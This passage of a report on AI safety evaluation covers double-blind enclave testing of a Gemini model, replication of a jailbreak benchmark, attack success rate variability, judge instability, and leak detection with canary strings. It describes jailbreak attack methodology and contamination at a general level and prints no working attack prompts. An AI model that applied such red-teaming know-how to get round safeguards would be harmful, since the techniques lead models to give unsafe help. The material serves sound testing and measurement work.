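2. **Attestation.** The chip signs a report of these hashes with a key derived from secrets that its manufacturer built in. Each party checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. To rule out an old report, it also sends a new random number that the report must include.
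3. **Approval by both parties.** Each party submits its code, with any secret sections hidden, and reviews the other's. The enclave will not run the code until both have approved it. The parties also agree who will receive the results.
4. **Encrypted loading.** The developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the prompts over encrypted connections that end inside the enclave. The attestation report includes the enclave's public key, so each party can be sure it is not connected to an impostor. The parties can upload their files before the code review ends.
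5. **The run.** The enclave gives the prompts to the model and records the responses.
6. **Release of results.** The enclave sends the results to whoever the parties chose, and then shuts down.

The code review is the difficult part because Google doesn't want outsiders to read the code that runs Gemini, but the evaluator needs to know that the code can't copy the prompts and send them to Google. Even secret code consists of ordinary operations, such as adding two lists of numbers. In the proposed solution, a program checks that the hidden sections use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can then approve the code without reading all of it. Evaluators can hide parts of their own scoring code in the same way.

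### Who held what

AVERI, a research institute that develops methods for auditing AI companies, carried out one run with prompts from MLCommons, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute carried out another with its own. Both runs used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

| Item | AVERI and MLCommons run | Singapore run |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | AVERI encrypted prompts from a reserve set of AILuminate that no model had ever processed | The institute used a private set about harmful content in Singapore's context |
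| Weights and model code | Google | Google |
| Computer | Google Cloud | Google Cloud |
| Responses | AVERI decrypted and graded them; Google could not see them | Google could not see them |
| Public scores | None | None |

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains why using real secrets mattered. OpenMined is the non-profit that makes PySyft, the software that coordinated the runs. Anthropic and the UK institute had tried an earlier version in 2024, but only with public material. They tested GPT-2, then five years old, on five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side had anything to lose if the protection failed.

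AVERI gave Google a confidential report on its run, and MINT Research reports that it took no payment for the work. It accepts free use of models from Google DeepMind and other developers. AVERI was less independent of the test than of the model, because its representatives had belonged to the MLCommons groups that wrote the benchmark's hazard definitions and violation rules.

### Limits of the pilot

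Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states plainly that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. The technical paper is more cautious and describes three ways in which the pilot fell short of the design.

AVERI could not inspect all the code or check it against the approved list, because Gemini depends on some of Google's proprietary software and replacing it with open-source versions would have taken too much work. AVERI accepted this limitation, but it lacked full proof that the code it had not inspected could not send the prompts out.

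Outsiders also could not reproduce some of the software. A hash is most useful when outsiders can build the program from its public source code and get the same hash, because they then know what it contains. Google publishes the source code and expected hashes for the enclave's operating system, and an outside party has validated the build process. But each build includes a private signing key, so nobody else can produce an identical copy.

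Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report in the pilot. Google also owned the model and hosted the computer, so AVERI relied partly on Google to prove that Google couldn't see AVERI's prompts. In the ideal design, each party verifies the report independently, and the protection fails only if the chip maker and the host of the computer work together.

None of this suggests that Google saw the prompts, and the arrangement was still much better than sending them through Google's ordinary interface. But all the evidence comes from the participants. All of the organisations involved wrote the paper together, and half of its 30 authors work at Google.

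Coordinating the legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. According to *Double Blind Evals*, encryption adds less than 5% to the computing work, although that figure comes from tests by the chip maker NVIDIA in 2023 and not from the pilot. The pilot used a single graphics processor. Larger models need many connected machines, and the next goal is to make the method work on them.

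### What an enclave cannot show

The paper describes the method but gives no benchmark scores, so the public can't learn from the pilot how safe Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is. Even if AVERI had published a score, readers would have had to trust AVERI's grading, because its staff labelled the responses after the run.

Readers would also have had to trust Google about the model. AVERI could not see the weights, and nothing in the paper shows that they matched those in the public product. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version of a model an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about how it works. An enclave could also include hashes of the weights and prompts in its signed results. If Google's public service could produce a signed record of the same weights, users would know that the test applied to the model they were using. The prompt hashes would link the run to a frozen pack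 if the tester had published commitments to the prompts beforehand.

Even with these improvements, an enclave can show only which code ran on which inputs. If the pack's hundred prompts repeat just twenty ideas, or if it includes a locksmith story with the box missing, the enclave will still run the prompts exactly as the tester wrote them. Someone other than the tester needs permission to read the prompts to find such faults.

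## Repeating the test with new attacks, new models or a later version

A team without access to the withheld prompts can test the original claim with its own prompts. It doesn't need the owner's permission, and it may find faults in the original test that rerunning the same prompts would repeat.

### Building a new set from the published design

MLCommons has published enough about its jailbreak benchmark for another team to build a similar test. It names the eight systems, whose weights anyone can download. It has also published its list of hazards, its standard for scoring responses and a taxonomy of attacks, which has eight categories and 17 more specific mechanisms. A team could:

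1. choose 24 seed prompts per hazard from the public set of about 12,000, or write new ones;
2. pick at least one published attack from each category, and choose its settings on separate development prompts;
3. build a judge that follows the scoring standard, and measure its errors on a human-labelled sample of the new responses;
4. write down which claims it is testing and what would count against them;
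5. send the plain and transformed prompts to the same eight systems.

New seeds make the second test more independent. MLCommons chose its 24 seeds for each hazard from 75 candidates. If another team came up with the same 75 candidates and picked 24 at random, about eight would match the originals, and the team would not know which ones.

The team also has to check which copy of each model it is testing. MLCommons used a compressed copy of Qwen 2.5 7B, so a team that downloaded the full weights would be testing a slightly different system.

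Claims about direction and order are the easiest to test this way. For example, Maple and colleagues found that Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave unsafe responses less often under attack than to plain requests. If another team found the same pattern in these models using different attacks and a more accurate judge, a fault in the original prompts or judge would be a less likely explanation. That team could also read the responses it collected to see whether the models had recognised the attacks or misunderstood them.

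### When the scores differ

Suppose two teams each write 200 attack prompts about the blue box and test the same three models. Their attack success rates are:

| Model | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 14% |
| B | 18% | 8% |
| C | 9% | 3% |

The second team's rates are less than half as high. The team may have written weaker stories, or its judge may count a response as unsafe only if it gives every step. Either would lower all three rates, so the difference doesn't refute the first result. Both teams found that A is the least safe model and C the safest, so the second test supports the ranking.

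If the second team had instead found 3% for A and 14% for C, that would be evidence against the ranking, because a weaker attack or a stricter judge would not normally reverse the order. The teams would need to check whether they had used different kinds of attack, since A might be vulnerable to attacks framed as stories and C to attacks written in cipher.

Agreement across several sets makes it less likely that the ranking depends on one team's choice of prompts. Three models can be ranked in six orders, so a new set would match the first by chance one time in six. Four new sets would all match it by chance one time in 1,296. But this calculation assumes the sets are independent. If every team used a judge that wrongly flags long responses, a long-winded model would look unsafe in all five sets.

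Safety tests tend to rank models similarly when they measure the same thing. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared rankings from newly generated prompts with rankings from existing tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, and found a correlation of 0.85. The correlation was close to zero when the existing tests also included content moderation tests. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ranked 12 models on four tests and found almost no agreement, 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those tests covered different risks, so a model could do well on one and badly on another without either test being wrong.

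Testing only a few models can also mislead. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and Shang, 2026) compared two tests of AI agents. With seven models, the tests seemed to produce roughly opposite rankings, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. MLCommons tested only eight systems, so a team that reuses them should add others.

Models in the middle of a ranking change position the most. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models under several combinations of benchmark and scoring method. The clearest outliers barely moved, but one model in the middle group moved nine places. A replication that swaps the fifth and sixth models is therefore much less troubling than one that moves the least safe model to the top.

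### Why published success rates are hard to match

Maple and colleagues could not always match the success rates in the original papers, partly because the papers define success differently. Suppose a model replies that opening the blue box takes patience and good tools, and gives some vague advice. That counts as a success if the model only has to avoid refusing, and perhaps if it has to make a real attempt to answer, but not if the response has to help someone open the box.

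Teams that share a definition may still use different judges or newer models, and an attack's name doesn't fully identify which version was run. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that one attack can have many variants and that a single published rate describes only one of them. MLCommons kept the settings that worked best on its development prompts, so a team that uses an attack's default settings should expect lower rates.

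Chance also makes it harder to match earlier results. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) found that success rates fell by up to 30 percentage points when a prompt had to work on more than one attempt. If researchers publish a prompt because it worked once, it may well fail for the next team.

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) repeated 30 published methods under settings matched to the original papers. Their success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 points on average, ranging from 16 points lower to 20 points higher. So a gap of five or six points is ordinary even when a team tries to copy the original conditions. To find the cause of a larger gap, a team can start from the original model and definition of success, then change one thing at a time until the rates diverge.

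### Changes in the system under test

Freezing a pack fixes the prompts and the scoring, but the model may become unavailable or behave differently. MLCommons selected ten systems, all available through the hosting company Together AI. The company changed its catalogue shortly afterwards, and two of them could not complete the test.

Losing two systems may have changed the headline result. MLCommons had aimed for five smaller and five larger systems but ended up with three smaller and five larger. If the original ten were split evenly, both lost systems were smaller ones. The three remaining smaller systems had an average gap of about 21 points. If the two lost systems had matched that average, the overall gap would have been about 10.3 points instead of 7.57.

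A model that stays available can still give different answers to the same request. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, wanted to use hosted models to judge partly finished solutions to arithmetic problems. They preregistered stability thresholds and planned to begin the main experiment only if the judge met them. Neither of their two attempts reached the main experiment.

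In the first, a model estimated how likely each of four solutions was to be correct. Zhu and Zhang repeated a tenth of the tasks and compared how the two runs ranked the solutions. The median correlation was 0.40, below the 0.90 they required, although the median change in the estimates was less than one percentage point.

The rankings changed because most of the solutions were nearly tied. In about 84% of the tasks, the four solutions were either all correct or all wrong, and the two closest estimates typically differed by less than a billionth, so a tiny change could reverse their order. Zhu and Zhang attribute this to their own task design. They simulated up to 500 samples per estimate and never reached the threshold.

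In the second attempt, a model ranked ten solutions in each of 100 requests. A day later, Zhu and Zhang sent the same requests to the same model name. They required 99 identical rankings and got 78, although nothing in the provider's records of the responses had changed. Most of the differences were small, and the top choice was the same in 95 cases.

They first suspected an overnight change at the provider, but in a follow-up, repeats agreed almost as often on different days (80.0%) as on the same day (80.5%). Models from four providers all had the problem, with typical same-day agreement of 74% to 88%.

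One possible cause is that hosting services process many customers' requests together, which can slightly alter the calculations. A further test used a privately hosted model with software designed to prevent this. Excluding malformed replies, the model's rankings agreed 98.7% of the time on a quiet server and 89.3% when the server was also handling other requests. Heavy traffic can therefore cause this much instability, but the test can't show that it did so at the commercial providers.

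A safety tester can't use these figures to predict how often a judge's labels will change, because a choice between "safe" and "unsafe" is more stable than a ranking of ten items. The tester can measure the rate by sending a sample of requests twice before setting any threshold. Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot with about 2% of their calls would have shown that neither threshold could be met.

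Testers should also record the model name that comes back with each response, because a provider can point a general name at a new version. Some providers also return a code for the system that produced the response, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI's code took 19 different values in one day of testing, and responses with the same code matched each other no more often than responses with different codes.

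A tester who has to replace a model should say so before analysing the results. For *APort Vault*, Uchibeke replaced one Gemini model with another and recorded the change in an addendum to his registered plan. He also used each provider's own interface instead of an intermediary, so he could tell which version had answered.

### Versions 0.5 and 1.0

Comparing two versions of a benchmark is harder still, because the test itself has changed. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, reported an average gap of 19.8 points for version 0.5 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark. In version 1.0 it was 7.57. It would be easy to conclude that models had become much better at resisting jailbreaks, but Maple and colleagues warn against this because almost everything else changed too:

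| | Version 0.5 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 39, unnamed | 8, named |
| Seed prompts | 1,200 in 12 hazards | 264 in 11 hazards |
| Attacks in the results | At least 19 | 11 |
| Judge | One model | Several models working in stages |
| Unsafe responses the judge missed | 17.1% | 16.4% |
| Safe responses the judge flagged | 29.7% | 37.9% |
| Unsafe share, plain requests | 20.11% | 11.08% |
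| Unsafe share, under attack | 39.93% | 18.65% |

The choice of systems could explain the whole fall, because the average gap for the smaller systems in version 1.0 was close to the old figure.

Plain requests may have drawn fewer unsafe responses in version 1.0 because MLCommons favoured seed requests that most systems had already answered safely in a screening test. Both versions average over the attacks, so adding a few weak ones lowers the gap. In version 0.5, the least effective attack had almost no effect.

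Readers can't correct for the judge's errors because, as in version 1.0, the published error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. The version 0.5 judge flagged 29.7% of the safe responses in its labelled set, but only 20.11% of all responses to plain requests in the benchmark.

Version 1.0 dropped the hazard of specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice, but this made no difference. The version 0.5 gap is still 19.8 points without that hazard.

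### A bridge run

To separate changes in the models from changes in the test, MLCommons would need a bridge run, in which the same systems take both versions. Suppose an old test covered systems A and B and found an average gap of 20 points. A new test covers C and D and finds an average of 8. The tester then runs all four systems on both tests:

| System | Gap on the old test | Gap on the new test |
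|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 13 |
| B | 18 | 9 |
| C | 19 | 10 |
| D | 15 | 6 |

Every system's gap is 9 points smaller on the new test, so the change of test accounts for 9 of the 12 points. The other 3 points reflect a real difference between the systems, since C and D have an average gap of 17 points on the old test, compared with 20 for A and B.

Real results would vary more between systems. If the drop ranged from 2 points for one system to 16 for another, the average could still be 9, but the tester couldn't use it to convert an individual system's score. The tester would also need more than four systems.

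The tester can partly link the old and new results with less work by scoring the old test's saved responses with the new judge. This requires no new responses and isolates the effect of changing the judge. The tester can then run the old seeds with the new attacks and continue changing one part at a time.

Maple and colleagues don't report testing the same models on both versions of the benchmark. Outsiders can't easily do this because they lack the attack prompts for both versions, and MLCommons' public results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, identifies the 39 systems only by number. MLCommons plans to change the judge, the source of the seeds and the range of attacks again in version 1.1. It could keep those results comparable with the current ones by saving copies of the current models' weights and testing them on both the current version and version 1.1.

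### Held-back rounds and canary strings

A benchmark that runs for years needs a supply of prompts that no developer has seen. One way to provide this is to write several rounds at the start and use them one at a time. For example, a tester could write 600 attack prompts, divide them at random into three rounds of 200, and publish salted commitments to all of them. Attacks made from the same seed should stay in the same round so that exposing one round doesn't reveal much of the next.

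Held-back rounds can also reveal a leak. Suppose a new model gives unsafe responses to 5% of the prompts in the used round and 20% of those in a fresh one. With 200 prompts in each round, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. General safety training should have helped about equally with both rounds, so the developer has probably trained on the used prompts or close copies of them.

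MLCommons already has such a reserve in AILuminate, which has more than 24,000 prompts per language, split between a public practice set and a private official set. MLCommons plans to take future jailbreak seeds from the official set.

Another way to detect a leak is to plant a canary string, a sequence of characters that should appear nowhere else. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data probably included a file containing it. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, attaches a canary to every private item. Its maintainers search a model's output for the exact string, then for near matches in case the model changes or omits characters.

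However, the same string is in the benchmark's public repository, so a model that reproduces it may have learned it there. The maintainers could infer a private leak only if the developer had never had access to the repository, which is hard to establish because the repository is public. It would be better to use separate strings for the public files, the private set and each approved recipient.

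A canary also misses leaks in which someone copies the prompts without the string. It can reveal a leak through the provider's logs only if the tester sends the string to the model, but sending it with every prompt may let the model recognise the test.

Statistical detectors are no substitute, because a clean result from a weak one doesn't rule out a leak. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* tested several on a model that had been contaminated and then trained further. Three averaged between 47% and 57% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. One that compared the model with a reference model scored 88% after the shortest period of further training.

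Even a small leak on the open web deserves attention, because filtering can make leaked test questions more common in training data. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, found that one popular quality filter ranked benchmark questions very highly. If a developer keeps only the top 5% of documents, a leaked question that survives the filter becomes about 20 times as common in the training data. Another filter had no such effect, and possibly neither would rank jailbreak prompts highly.

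### Replacing and retiring prompts

Testers sometimes expose their own material on purpose. Goel and colleagues kept the version 0.5 attacks from the public but described them privately to the owners of the tested systems. Developers can then fix the weaknesses, but the tester should treat those attacks as exposed.

Replacing exposed prompts can distort a comparison over time. Suppose a model gave 30 unsafe responses to 200 prompts last year, a rate of 15%. Someone then leaks 20 of the prompts, which had produced 16 of the 30 unsafe responses. If the tester drops those prompts and tests the unchanged model again, its rate falls to 14 out of 180, or 7.8%. The tester should therefore recalculate last year's rate on the same 180 prompts, and report results for the replacements separately until several systems have been tested on both sets.

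Publishing retired prompts lets researchers check the old labels and look for duplicates. Before publishing a retired attack, the tester should check that it no longer works on models people still use, including downloadable ones, and that no later round depends on the same template. Maple and colleagues say they will keep the version 1.0 attack prompts private at least until the benchmark moves to the official seeds, but they don't promise to publish them afterwards.

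After a leak, the tester should issue a new version of the pack and report:

- how many prompts leaked, from which hazards and attack categories, and whether the labels or judge instructions leaked too;
- when the leak began, or the earliest date it could have begun, and how the tester found it;
- who had access to the material, as far as the tester knows;
- which published results came from models that finished training before that date;
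- each affected system's rate with and without the leaked prompts;
- which prompts the tester replaced, and how the old and new ones compare on the same systems.

The report shouldn't quote the leaked prompts or link to them, since this would spread them further.
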